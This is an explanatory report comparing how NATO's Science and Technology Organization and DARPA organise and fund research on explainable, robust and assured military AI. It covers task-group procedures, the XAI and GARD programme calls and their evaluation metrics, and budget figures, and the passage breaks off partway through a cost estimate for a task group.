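# NATO research on trustworthy AI and DARPA's programmes on explainability, robustness and assured autonomy compared

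## What are the two research bodies, and what do they mean by trustworthy AI?

In machine learning, a computer program derives its behaviour from example data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Armed forces want such programs for searching images, planning maintenance and steering unmanned vehicles. A program that is right most of the time can still fail in ways its makers did not foresee, and its users often cannot see why it gave a particular answer. Research on trustworthy AI aims for systems whose users can tell when to rely on them. NATO, the defence alliance of 32 North American and European countries, pursues this research through its Science and Technology Organization (STO). The United States also pursues it through its own agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

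### The two organisations

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) serves the alliance's member countries and its political and military leaders. NATO formed it by merging two older research bodies after a decision at the 2010 Lisbon summit, according to the online overview *Science and Technology Organization*. A Science and Technology Board directs the work, and its national members typically run their countries' defence research budgets. The NATO Chief Scientist chairs the board. Steen Søndergaard began a three-year term in that post on 1 July 2025, as NATO (2025) announced. The STO employs few of its researchers. According to its *2024 Highlights*, about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts take part in more than 400 joint activities at any given time, paid by their national employers. The main exception is a maritime research centre in La Spezia, Italy, where in-house staff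 work for paying customers, mostly within NATO.

Eight committees plan the joint activities, each in its own field, such as information systems, sensors, or human factors and medicine. Descriptions from 2022 and 2023 list seven. The STO has since added the Technology and Science Incubation Panel, which covers early-stage technologies and was due to start work in 2025. The NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Notification of a “G17” Grade Vacancy* advertised for an executive officer for the panel in early 2026.

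The STO's work on machine learning has no single start date. In *Artificial Intelligence Review*, a survey from the Chief Scientist's office, Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022) covered the organisation's AI research from 2010 to 2021, a period that began before the merger. They found that AI techniques were more often a means to some other military goal than the subject of the research. A large share of the activities applied AI to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, including reading images from aircraft and satellites. NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021, which they treat as a sign of how important the subject had become to the alliance.

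DARPA is a research and development agency within the US Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense). The US government created it in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and DARPA describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise for national security. Its programme managers choose the problems and set the goals, and outside teams from companies, universities and laboratories, which the agency calls performers, do the research. Six technical offices run the programmes. The office that covers AI is the Information Processing Techniques Office, a name from the agency's early decades that DARPA (2026) restored in May 2026. Documents from the years before call it the Information Innovation Office. Another of the six, the Strategic Technology Office, shares the abbreviation STO with the NATO body but is unrelated to it.

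DARPA came to machine learning, at first indirectly, much earlier than the period the NATO survey covers. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, trace the work to a 1971 programme on understanding speech. DARPA and the researchers agreed to aim for a system that could, within five years, follow connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and fewer than 10 per cent errors of meaning. They left the method open, and one team at Carnegie Mellon University tried a statistical model trained on data. Closely related models were still in use half a century later. DARPA later ran programmes on neural networks, the technique behind most current AI. In May 2017 it launched a programme on explainable AI, which made the user's ability to understand a learned model a research goal in its own right.

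### Why a model that passes its tests can fail in use

A classifier might label the vehicles in aerial photographs as trucks, buses or tanks. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha illustrate the agency's work with a similar case, in which an analyst has far more imagery than anyone could look through and a system recommends a picture because it shows two trucks at a loading site.

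To build the classifier, developers collect photographs in which people have labelled the vehicles. They choose a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The developers keep some labelled photographs out of training to test the network. If it labels 98 per cent of those correctly, its test accuracy is 98 per cent.

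That figure measures performance on photographs like the ones in the collection. Alspector and Dietterich wrote in 2020 that the methods then available worked only where the situations met in use resembled the training data, and that dealing with surprises remained an open research problem. The classifier can fail in several ways once it is used outside testing.

The mix of images may change even if each image looks familiar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the test photographs contained a truck and the classifier labelled 98 per cent of each half correctly. An air force then runs it on 100,000 photographs of open country, of which only 100 contain a truck. The classifier finds 98 of those, but it also reports trucks in 2 per cent of the other 99,900 photographs, which makes 1,998 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in twenty is real, although overall accuracy is still 98 per cent.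 Gunning and Aha say that false alarms like these commonly burden intelligence analysts, who have to weed them out by hand.

A system's input may also change after training. For example, snow may cover ground that was green in every training photograph, or a new camera may render colours differently. Sometimes the meaning of a label changes instead, as when an opponent starts to carry missiles in vehicles that look like delivery vans. Researchers call this change in meaning concept drift, and Gunning and Aha list it as another weakness of the tools that analysts use.

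A third source of failure can be present in the model from the start. If most of the trucks in the collection stood on pale concrete, the network can reach a low loss by responding to the concrete, and it then misses a truck on a forest track. The test will not reveal this, because the test photographs came from the same collection and show the same concrete.

Finally, an opponent may try to cause the error. A crew that knows or guesses how the classifier works can paint the roof of a truck with a pattern that makes the classifier label the truck a bus, while a person looking at the same photograph still sees a truck.

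### Explainability, robustness and assurance

These failures call for different remedies, and researchers have separate terms for them. Explainability is an AI system's ability to give reasons for its outputs that its user can understand and use. An explainable classifier might outline the part of the photograph that counted most towards the label "truck". If the outline falls on the concrete and misses the vehicle, the analyst has found a fault that the accuracy figure did not show.

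Robustness is the ability of a system to maintain its performance when conditions change or someone attacks it. The term means little until someone specifies the conditions. For example, testers can photograph the same vehicles in clear weather, haze and snow, and compare the share of images a classifier labels correctly in each. If it scores 98 per cent in clear weather, 95 in haze and 60 in snow, it is fairly robust to haze but not to snow. Good results in bad weather do not show how the system will perform under attack, because an attacker looks for the classifier's weakest point.

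The painted roof is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Let *x* be a photograph, *y* its correct label and *f*(*x*) the label the model gives. At first the model is right, so *f*(*x*) = *y*. The attacker looks for a change *d*, within some limit, such that *f*(*x* + *d*) is no longer *y*, although a person would still answer *y*. For an attacker who can edit the image file, the limit might be a tiny change to each pixel. For a truck crew, it is whatever they can do with paint and netting. A system's robustness is its ability to resist such inputs.

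Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often present it as an assurance case, a structured argument that supports each claim with evidence. For the classifier, the top claim might be that analysts can safely use it as a first filter in daylight over farmland in summer. The evidence would include test results under those conditions, a record of how often analysts catch its mistakes, and a rule for switching it off when snow falls. If a commander later wants the label to trigger a weapon without an analyst checking it first, the argument no longer holds, even though the model hasn't changed, and someone has to make a new one.

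A system can have any of these properties without the others. A much simpler classifier might use a single rule, that a vehicle is a truck if it is longer than eight metres and shows a gap between cab and load. Anyone could follow its reasoning, but they could also defeat it by stretching a tarpaulin over the gap, and its explanation for the wrong answer ("no gap, so no truck") would still be accurate. A large neural network trained on images with snow, haze and painted roofs may cope with all of them but offer no reasons that a person could use. An opaque and fragile model may still have a sound assurance case if its only job is to sort a queue of photographs that analysts will read to the end anyway, since a mistake then only wastes some of their time.

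The properties do help one another. Developers can use an explanation that points at the concrete to see where robustness is likely to fail, and robustness tests supply evidence for an assurance case. Gunning and Aha argue that users need to explore a system's behaviour in borderline cases, including how someone could deceive it, to judge when to trust it. An analyst who knows about a weakness can work around it, but an opponent can still exploit it.

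### Shared topics, different vocabularies

The STO has no common definitions of these terms, as might be expected when its experts work for many different national employers. Granak and colleagues caution that its activities build on national efforts and "do not rely on approved STO-wide language", so readers should expect inconsistencies. Their survey still covers all of these subjects. It recommends that AI in human-machine systems be explainable and that designers verify and validate the people and the software together as a team. The open research challenges it lists include the robustness of machine-learning tools and their resilience to manipulated inputs, from training through to the finished product.

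The word "assurance" can have a broad meaning in NATO research. Trifiletti's *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise* describes an STO team from about 2023, led by staff of the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. The team worked mainly on protecting AI systems from attack and hoped to expand into assurance, which it took to mean roughly the conditions under which people trust AI systems enough to use them productively. One of its leaders, Christina Liaghati, gave the example of an officer who does not fully understand an AI tool and goes back to older methods. That is a real problem, but solving it is different from proving that the tool is safe, because an officer may distrust a system with an excellent assurance case or trust one that has none. Before combining the findings of two NATO groups, a reader therefore has to check what each group meant by its terms.

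DARPA, by contrast, wrote a definition of explainability into its programme. According to Gunning and Aha, the definition requires AI systems to explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how they will behave in future. The agency preferred "explainable" to near-synonyms such as "interpretable" and "transparent" because it wanted to measure success by the effect on the user. It wanted users to "appropriately trust" the system, which means relying on it where it is dependable and doubting it where it is not. By that standard, Liaghati's officer trusts too little, while an analyst who accepts all 1,998 false alarms trusts too much.

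Funded teams can test their systems against a definition of this kind. However, an image classifier that any painted roof can fool would still satisfy it, provided the system made that weakness plain to its users. DARPA's definition of explainable AI is therefore narrower than trustworthy AI, and the agency has addressed deception and safety in separate programmes.

The comparison covers budgets, methods, outputs and influence. Budgets are hard to compare because Congress approves a single budget for DARPA, whereas the cost of the STO's joint research is spread across its members' payrolls. NATO's experts work together towards a common report, while DARPA sets a goal and pays several teams to reach it in different ways.

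The outputs differ in how easy they are to inspect. Granak and colleagues note that most of the STO reports they surveyed require a login, which the organisation gives to people from allied and partner nations, and only some are open to everyone. According to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, the agency places no publication restrictions on the fundamental research it funds, though it withholds information such as the performance details of military systems. Influence is the hardest of the four to establish, because neither body puts its own results into service. The STO advises governments and commanders, who may not act on the advice, and DARPA leaves implementation to partners in the armed forces and industry.

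## How does a NATO task group work, and how does a DARPA programme work?

A task group at the STO begins with a proposal from national experts, and a DARPA programme begins with a public call for proposals.

### How the STO starts an activity

Ideas for new work can come from member nations, scientists in the STO's network, STO committees or other NATO bodies. Trifiletti reports that Tien Pham, a researcher at MITRE, helped to launch two teams on AI while on the Information Systems Technology (IST) panel, the committee that runs most of the STO's research on machine-learning methods. MITRE colleagues went on to lead both teams in about 2023. One was the team on protecting AI systems from attack that Christina Liaghati helped to lead, and the other looked at how NATO could adopt AI faster.

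The proposers fill in a form called the Technical Activity Proposal. An example from the same panel, though not about AI, is NATO STO's *Secure Underwater Communications for Heterogeneous Network-enabled Operations* (2019). The United Kingdom offered to be the lead nation, and its defence laboratory, Dstl, supplied both the team leader and the panel member who would act as mentor. The proposers asked for three years from July 2019 and left the dates of panel and board approval for the STO's Paris office to fill in.

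Sources differ on how many nations must support an activity before it can start. NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* sets the minimum at four for every activity. An older set of slides for the vehicle technology panel, NATO STO's *AVT Briefing to Newcomers*, gives the same minimum and also applies it to exploratory teams. Trifiletti, however, puts the minimum for an exploratory team at two. The STO does not formally count exploratory teams among its technical teams, so some panels may apply a looser rule to them. For a task group, four is the better-supported figure. The difference did not matter to the MITRE-led teams, which had the support of more than ten countries and NATO bodies.

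The responsible committee considers the proposal at one of its two business meetings a year. Each nation on the committee says whether it would commit people and resources, and the committee must then endorse the proposal unanimously. If members are unsure whether the idea is feasible, the committee can set up an exploratory team, normally on its own authority. The team usually has a year to find out whether a larger activity is worth starting and, if it is, completes the proposal for a task group. Experts with a more mature idea can skip the exploratory team.

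A task group also needs the approval of the Science and Technology Board, which normally gives it by a silence procedure. The board's members have two weeks to object to the proposal, and if nobody does, the group can begin.

### What happens when a nation objects

The STO therefore requires consensus twice, first in the committee and then on the board. NATO RTO's *RTO New Member Welcome Booklet* (2011) gives the fullest account of what follows an objection. The STO's predecessor, the Research and Technology Organisation (RTO), wrote it for new members of its board and panels. If a nation broke the silence, the members first tried to settle the matter among themselves. If they failed, it went to the board's next executive session, in March or September. Each nation could send up to three members to the board, but only one of them could vote, and the same rule applied to the panels.

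The STO kept at least part of this arrangement. A document from SSB, Turkey's defence procurement agency, which cites the STO's operating procedures of January 2013, gives the same allowance of three board representatives per country. If the timetable has also stayed the same, one government's objection can delay a task group by about half a year.

Approving a project does not oblige a nation to join it, which makes unanimity easier to reach. A government with no interest in a topic can let the proposal pass and send nobody. It has a reason to object only if it thinks the work would do harm, for instance by exposing a weakness in equipment it uses.

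Governments again have a say when a team finishes its work. Under the 2011 rules, the board reviewed and endorsed any conclusions that were to go to senior NATO bodies. STO publications are still not NATO policy. Even the AI survey by Granak and colleagues, which came from the Chief Scientist's office, carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official position of NATO or any government.

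### Three years of work and a report

Nations appoint the members of a task group. The group may run for at most three years, a limit that only the board could extend, according to the 2011 booklet. Granak and colleagues describe the normal length as three years "unless delayed". The sponsoring panel reviews progress, and one of its members mentors the group. The group writes a technical report at the end, and may also hold field trials or demonstrate a technology before then.

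The STO decides early on who may take part in an activity and who may read the results. VTÚ's *Navrhy novych aktivit NATO STO podzim 2024* (2024), a Czech military research institute's list of proposed activities, gives a classification for each one before work begins. The lowest of the five levels is public release. The next is NATO Unclassified, which covers the reports that require a login. The other three, Restricted, Confidential and Secret, require a security clearance.

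The STO's website shows only a catalogue entry for a finished report at one of these three levels. To read the report itself, a person has to apply through a national contact and show a need to know the contents. An outsider can therefore often learn that a study exists, who ran it and when it ended, but cannot check what it found. Granak and colleagues put only a minority of the AI activities they surveyed at these levels.

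### From multimedia analysis to robustness

One series of STO activities shows how these steps connect. In it, a question about trust came out of work on social media as a source of military intelligence, which the task group SAS-IST-102 studied between 2013 and 2016. The group concluded that analysts lacked methods and tools for handling the large amounts of unstructured material.

An exploratory team, IST-ET-086, took up part of that problem in 2015. The team wanted to analyse text, images, video and speech together, so that a finding in one medium could direct a search in another. For instance, a name in a written report might prompt a search through hours of video. The team recommended collecting and labelling data, and developing machine-learning tools to recognise events from combinations of media.

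Their work led to task group IST-144, on content-based multimedia analytics, which ran from 2016 to 2020. The group demonstrated several techniques in a realistic military scenario, including indexing moving images, interpreting video with machine learning, and using the results of text analysis to guide image searches. It also studied how allies could run such tools across computers in different places.

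The demonstrations did not show whether a commander could rely on the tools. Granak and colleagues report that more research and performance measurement are needed because false-alarm rates are high on the large data sets typical of defence. The truck classifier had the same problem.

IST-144 concluded that the armed forces would have to establish the robustness and accountability of a system that uses machine learning before they could trust it. The group considered robustness essential to keeping any military system available and its data intact. For accountability, decision-makers would have to be able to document how a system worked and show why particular sensor readings had led it to recommend a particular action. The group expected this documentation to become harder as systems grew, until it was too complex for people to manage.

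Accountability in this sense overlaps with explainability, but it serves a different audience. An analyst needs an explanation while deciding whether to believe an alert, while an investigator may need to know months later why a commander acted on it. A coloured outline around a truck could satisfy the analyst but be of little use to the investigator, who would also want to know which software version was running and what the sensors had recorded.

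The STO set up another task group, IST-169, to pursue these two requirements, and it was still at work when Granak and colleagues published their survey in 2022. *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, which won the best paper prize at an STO symposium, makes the same argument. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research institute, has published its own version, so some of this work is available from a national institute as well as from the STO's library.

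Nobody had planned at the outset to study robustness. People who had tried to build a military tool identified the obstacle themselves, which is an advantage of the STO's method. But the method is also slow. It took about five years to get from the exploratory team to the end of IST-144, and the group that was to examine the obstacle needed several more. Machine learning changed a great deal between 2015 and 2020.

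### DARPA's call for proposals

DARPA fixes the research question before any outside researcher joins. The programme manager publishes it in a broad agency announcement, a public call for proposals that also contains the schedule, the planned tests and the contract terms. David Gunning was the manager for the call *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), and Hava Siegelmann for *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019). In both calls DARPA ruled out research that would mainly bring gradual improvements to existing practice.

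DARPA published the XAI call on 10 August 2016 and set a deadline of 1 November for full proposals, which gave applicants less than twelve weeks. For GARD they had just over eight. Applicants could first send a short abstract to learn whether the agency was interested. The full XAI proposal had to state what they were trying to do, how people did it at the time and with what limitations, who would benefit, how long it would take and what it would cost.

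Each call divides the work into technical areas, and a proposal has to address a particular one. XAI had two. In the first, several teams would each build a complete system, with an explainable learned model and an interface that presents the explanation to a user. DARPA suggested three approaches but left the choice to the teams. They could alter a neural network to make its internal features easier to interpret, use a simpler kind of model from the start, or treat an existing model as a black box and infer an approximate explanation from its inputs and outputs. The second area was for psychologists, who would advise the other teams on what makes an explanation effective.

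GARD also had two areas. Teams in the first would develop theory, defences against deception, or both. One team in the second would build a testbed, the software for testing the defences against attacks. An organisation could apply for both areas, but DARPA would not let it work in both, because an organisation that helped to build the test would have an interest in its own defence passing.

DARPA accepted applications from foreign organisations, within the limits of security and export rules. It was stricter with US government laboratories, which could apply to XAI only if they showed that the private sector could not do the work and that they had legal authority to compete with industry. Government laboratories are central to the STO's research. Dstl, for example, took part in the underwater communications proposal.

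### Phases, tests and deliverables

DARPA planned XAI as a four-year programme in two phases. The first was to last 18 months, and teams would demonstrate their systems on problems of their own choosing. These had to involve either analysing images, video and other data or controlling a simulated autonomous vehicle. In the second phase, which was to last 30 months, the teams would work on common problems defined by the government's evaluator.

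For each common problem, the teams would receive a description of the task and either training data or a simulator. They would train a model, connect it to their explanation interface and give the system to users, who would carry out a related task with its help. The evaluator would then measure how accurate the model was and how much the explanations helped users understand and manage it. The evaluator would also test existing machine-learning methods with a basic interface, as a baseline for judging whether users did well because of the explanations or because the task was easy.

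DARPA acknowledged in the call that measuring the value of an explanation was itself a research problem. The teams therefore had to propose their own measures for the first phase, and the evaluator worked with them on better ones for the second. This gave the teams some influence over the standard DARPA would later judge them by.

The GARD teams faced numerical targets from the start. DARPA defined them with four accuracy figures. Let *N* be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, and *P* its accuracy under attack with no defence. Let *B* be its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and *M* its accuracy under attack with the new one. The first measure is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers:

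(*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

The second compares that recovery with what the existing defence achieves:

(*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image classifier is right 90 per cent of the time in normal use and 10 per cent under attack. An existing defence raises accuracy under attack to 30 per cent, and a new one raises it to 58 per cent. The new defence recovers 48 of the 80 percentage points lost, a score of 0.6. It also gains 48 points where the existing defence gained 20, a score of 2.4. The targets rose with each phase.

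| Phase | Length | New difficulty | Target for images (recovery / gain over existing defence) | Target for sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One sensor | Above 0.3 / 1.3 | Above 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 18 months | Several sensors, combined attacks | Above 0.7 / 2 | Above 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | 18 months | Different types of sensor together, defences that adapt | Above 0.95 / 3 | Above 0.95 / 100 |

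The invented defence would pass the first phase comfortably. It would fail the second because its recovery is too low, although its gain over the old method is large enough. To reach the final recovery target of 0.95, it would have to raise accuracy under attack above 86 per cent, close to the 90 per cent the classifier reaches when it is not attacked.

The target of 100 for sound and video is odd because a defence can hardly recover more than all of the lost accuracy. It can therefore do 100 times better than the existing method only if that method recovers less than 1 per cent. DARPA noted in 2019 that research on attacks against audio systems was scarce and that no physical audio attacks or defences had appeared in the literature. The target made some sense if one assumed this would not change. If other researchers published even a modestly effective defence and DARPA adopted it as the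 baseline, the target would become impossible to meet.

The tests were also limited to published attacks. DARPA told the teams not to invent their own, although the testbed team had to add new attacks as they appeared in the literature. A good score would therefore show that a defence withstood publicly known methods, but an opponent might have others.

XAI performers also had to submit technical and spending reports every month, present their work at six programme reviews and host DARPA staff at least once a year. At the end they had to deliver their software, source code, documentation and a final report. GARD performers had monthly calls with the programme manager, and the testbed had to be usable by other organisations.

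### Control of the work

A DARPA programme manager has much more control over the research question than anyone in the STO. The STO does set priorities. In 2024 it had ten broad research areas with 42 more specific targets, and NATO listed AI and autonomy among nine technologies of special interest. But a task group forms only if experts propose one and their governments release them to work on it. If fewer than four nations care enough about a subject, the STO will not study it in a task group, however important the Chief Scientist thinks it is.

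DARPA's performers also have some freedom, mostly over methods. In XAI they chose their first test problems too, and the evaluator was to draw on these when designing the common test problems. In GARD the evaluator and the testbed team would suggest scenarios, and all performers could join the discussion. But performers could not change the programme's question, whereas the experts in the IST-144 series changed theirs when their work on video search led them to accountability.

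One nation can prevent a task group from starting, but stopping one that is under way is less straightforward. The 2011 rules gave the board the power to adjust current activities and to set the policy for disbanding teams. Governments can also act informally, since they pay the experts and can give them other work. The rules required a team to include at least four nations, so a group of four would fall below the minimum if one left. NATO (2025) acknowledges in its science and technology strategy that the nations' "sovereign policy and funding decisions" shape the capacity of its research network.

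In both calls, DARPA reserved the right to fund a proposal in increments, with options for further work at the end of a phase. If a team does badly in the first phase, DARPA can decline the next option and stop funding that team while the others carry on. It could also choose several proposals at the outset, or only one, or none. Since the teams pursue different methods, the programme can survive the failure of any one of them. A task group has less protection because its members work towards a single report and may have nobody to replace an expert who leaves.

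### How failure shows

An exploratory team that advises against a larger study has done its job, so the lack of a successor does not prove that anything went wrong. In their chapter on unmanned vehicles, Granak and colleagues note that many of the activities were exploratory and had few clear findings. Some of them later led to task groups and conferences. The group IST-106 worked from 2011 to 2014 on combining information from different sources. The STO then reorganised it, and the research continued under other activities. An outsider cannot tell from such a summary whether the group had failed, finished its work or lost its members.

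A missed GARD target is easier to recognise. For example, a defence that recovers 60 per cent of the lost accuracy has missed a target of 70 per cent. DARPA still left room for judgement by planning to weigh the scores against the type of attack, the computing power the defence used and other measures, since a defence could exceed its target and still need too much computing power to be practical. It also warned that a team could make one of the secondary measures look good by pairing a weak attack with a weak defence. A precise score can therefore mislead a reader who doesn't know which attack produced it.

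The XAI call contained no comparable thresholds for how much an explanation had to help, so a failure to meet the programme's goals would have been less obvious. The evaluator could still find that users did no better with explanations than without them. A task group that reports on the state of a field seldom tests its ideas with this kind of comparison.

### Who may read the results

In the XAI call, DARPA expected that teams could meet its goals through unrestricted fundamental research, meaning basic or applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Anyone doing other kinds of research would need written permission before releasing anything, and DARPA advised them to allow four weeks to get it. Both arrangements could apply within one contract, so a company might do restricted work while its university subcontractor published freely.

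DARPA also encouraged XAI teams to make their software open source, and it listed publications among GARD teams' required deliverables. Other researchers could then repeat an experiment or attack a defence themselves. That is much harder with an STO report behind a login, even when its contents are harmless.

DARPA excluded attacks on military systems and work on military data sets from GARD, and it told the testbed team not to imitate any particular system in service. These limits would make the results easier to publish but less relevant to the equipment that soldiers use. In an STO group, by contrast, government experts can discuss military problems at whatever classification the nations have agreed on. A closed report may therefore contain more of what a commander needs to know, though outside researchers cannot check it.

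### Demonstrations at the STO and literature reviews at DARPA

The STO's work usually produces a report and DARPA's usually produces software, but there are many exceptions. IST-144, an STO task group, built and demonstrated working techniques. During exercises for the crews of airborne radar aircraft, another task group, HFM-268, tried out a method for measuring how well people and systems perform a mission together. Granak and colleagues report that this work produced a workable way to collect realistic data for decisions about buying equipment.

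The STO's maritime research centre in La Spezia is a larger exception. It has its own staff and paying customers, so it does not depend on volunteers from four nations. It has used AI to recognise targets and classify images in programmes on hunting mines and detecting submarines with unmanned vehicles. During the COVID-19 pandemic the centre applied its forecasting methods to infection figures, and Granak and colleagues report that these methods outperformed the others available.

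The centre, known as CMRE, is nevertheless part of the STO and answers to the same board. It presented its latest annual report to the board in April 2026, publishing one version online and giving board members a printed version with a higher classification (CMRE, 2026). The volunteers also use the centre's work. For example, the proposers of the task group on underwater communications listed two workshops held there, in 2017 and 2018, as the related activity.

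DARPA paid for some work that an STO group could have produced, such as summaries of existing research and theoretical papers. The psychologists in XAI had to deliver a draft summary of existing theories of explanation after six months and a final one after a year. In GARD, the teams working on theory could show progress through papers, and in the second phase at least two of these had to offer general results to the research community.

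The difference is that DARPA wanted the psychologists to turn the theories they read about into a computer model and use it to predict how well the other teams' explanations would work. DARPA would then compare the predictions with the evaluation results, which could show that even a persuasive summary of the literature was a poor guide to how well explanations work.

In 2017 and 2018 the STO held a specialists' meeting, IST-158, to challenge the IST-144 group's foundational work. Experts from military agencies, companies and universities discussed the problem and presented tools for searching video and text. Such a meeting can expose a bad assumption that a numerical test would miss, such as an unrealistic scenario, but determining whether one tool finds more trucks than another requires running both on the same pictures.

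## How much does each spend, and can the sums be compared?

In a DARPA programme, the agency pays for testing, including the pictures, the computers and the people who compare the results. Its annual budget documents show how much it sets aside. In an STO task group, the experts' employers pay, mostly through salaries they would pay anyway. A comparison therefore has to use published figures for DARPA and an estimate for the STO.

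### DARPA's budget for three programmes

Each year DARPA sends Congress budget documents that give three figures for each programme, covering the previous fiscal year, the current one and the next. (Fiscal year 2020 began in October 2019.) The figure for the next year is only a request. The figure for the current year normally shows what the programme has after Congress has passed the budget. The figure for the previous year, marked "final" in the table, also reflects later transfers, so it is the closest the documents come to a record of spending.

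Most of the figures come from the information technology volume of DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), which covers XAI and Assured Autonomy, a programme on keeping vehicles and other autonomous machines safe when part of their software has learned its behaviour from data. The GARD figures come from the 2019 basic research volume. The 2017 figure comes from the 2018 edition of the exhibit.

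| Programme ($ million) | 2017 (final) | 2018 (final) | 2019 (enacted) | 2020 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | 11.090 | 17.446 | 18.830 | 26.050 |
| Assured Autonomy | none | 15.700 | 17.520 | 25.550 |
| GARD | none | none | 6.100 | 17.244 |
| Total | 11.090 | 33.146 | 42.450 | 68.844 |

DARPA's total grew sixfold in three years, largely because Assured Autonomy and GARD joined XAI. In 2018 DARPA described Assured Autonomy as an outgrowth of XAI, and it funded both as applied research. It funded GARD as basic research, which lays foundations for later technology.

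The 2020 figures are the least certain, because they are requests and a programme does not always get what DARPA asks for. For 2019, DARPA requested $22.0 million for XAI, but the programme had $18.8 million after Congress passed the budget, about a seventh less. Assured Autonomy had $17.5 million of the $18.0 million requested. If XAI's 2020 request of $26.1 million had been cut by the same proportion as its 2019 request, the programme would have had about $22.3 million.

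A programme can also disappear from the list. In early 2018 DARPA requested $9 million for Adversarial AI for RF, which was meant to protect AI in radio and electronic-warfare equipment from deception. A year later the same part of the budget no longer listed it. DARPA may have moved or renamed the programme, but it would be wrong to count the request as robustness spending under that budget line.

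The table does not cover the full life of any programme. XAI's planned four years ran into fiscal year 2021. The table misses more of GARD, which began later and was also planned to last four years. If DARPA had spent its 2020 request for GARD every year for four years, the programme would have cost about $69 million. This rough estimate suggests that GARD was about the same size as XAI.

### The three programmes within DARPA's AI spending

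In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign to spend $2 billion on AI over five years, an average of $400 million a year. The campaign quickly affected the budget for a larger project on AI and human-machine cooperation, which included XAI and Assured Autonomy. In February 2018 DARPA expected that project to need $90.8 million in 2020. By March 2019 it was requesting $161.2 million, and it attributed the increase to new AI programmes.

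XAI and Assured Autonomy gained from this growth, but other subjects gained more. The two programmes accounted for 48 per cent of the project's money in 2018 and 32 per cent of the 2020 request. Much of the rest was for new work, such as merging data from many sources and recognising patterns in sequences of events.

Together, the 2020 requests for XAI, Assured Autonomy and GARD came to about 17 per cent of AI Next's yearly average. The share depends on which programmes count as research on trustworthy AI. Learning with Less Labels, for which DARPA requested $14.5 million, was mainly about training models on fewer labelled examples, but its plans included methods for handling data in use that differ from the training data. Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, at $24.1 million, was meant to speed up military approval and certification, and listed robustness among the problems to solve. Including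 both raises the share to 27 per cent.

DARPA's later budgets are consistent with the scale of AI Next. For 2023 it requested $412 million for AI, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022). That was a tenth of the agency's total request and less than half of the $883 million it requested for microelectronics. The AI figure covers all AI research, so it doesn't show how much was for research on trust.

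DARPA's total budget has grown steadily. The Computing Research Association's *Department of Defense FY 2023 Request* (2022) puts it at $3.50 billion in 2021 and $3.87 billion in 2022. For 2023 the government requested $4.12 billion for DARPA while proposing cuts of 10 to 16 per cent in the Department of Defense's three main research accounts. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $4.41 billion for 2025, $4.79 billion for 2026 and a request for $5.04 billion for 2027. The 2026 total includes $467 million from a separate spending law. XAI's largest annual figure, the $26.1 million requested for 2020, is less than 1 per cent of any of these totals.

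Spending on a subject has also become harder to follow from year to year. XAI and Assured Autonomy came under the budget heading Information & Communications Technology, and GARD under Defense Research Sciences. These headings had $353 million and $280 million respectively in 2025, but have nothing in 2026. DARPA now uses broader headings such as Warfighting Performance and Emerging Opportunities. The department's list gives totals only for these headings, with no separate lines for newer programmes such as SABER, which looks for weaknesses in battlefield AI, or AI Quantified, which seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do.

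### What one team receives

DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for SABER, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The official notice, reprinted in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), dates the award to 1 February 2026.

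A University of Maryland team won $3.1 million for GARD, according to *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, an announcement from the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies. Intel, which led another GARD team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, called its four-year project a "multimillion-dollar" effort.

These sums come out of the programme budgets, so adding them to the figures in the table would count the same money twice. A team may also receive less than the announced value if DARPA declines the later options. One award does not indicate what a programme costs, since DARPA planned several for GARD.

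### Who pays for the STO's research

The cost of a task group is spread across the budgets of the ministries, government laboratories, universities and companies that employ its members, and may not be recorded separately in any of them. An engineer who spends every other Friday on an STO study costs the employer a tenth of a salary, but few employers would record that as spending on NATO research. Calculating the full cost would require time sheets from each member's employer.

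The STO has some costs of its own. NATO's members jointly fund its permanent offices, including the Chief Scientist's office and the Paris office that supports the panels. Those offices serve all of the STO's activities, so a task group on robust AI accounts for only a small part of their cost. Customers of the maritime research centre in La Spezia pay for ships, sensors and research on submarines as well as AI, so counting the centre's whole budget would greatly overstate the STO's spending on trustworthy AI.

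The US defence budget includes an Army item called NATO Research and Development, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the American contribution to STO research. The Department of War lists $4.0 million for the item in 2025, $5.0 million in 2026 and a request for $5.1 million in 2027. The name does not establish that any of this money goes to the STO, and the item belongs to a category for developing components and prototypes, which is very different from paying an expert to write part of a report.

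### An estimate for one task group

A rough estimate is still possible. The main cost of a task group is its members' time, so the calculation multiplies the number of experts, the share of their working time they give to the group, the number of years, and the cost of employing one of them for a year:

cost = experts × share of time × years × cost per person-year

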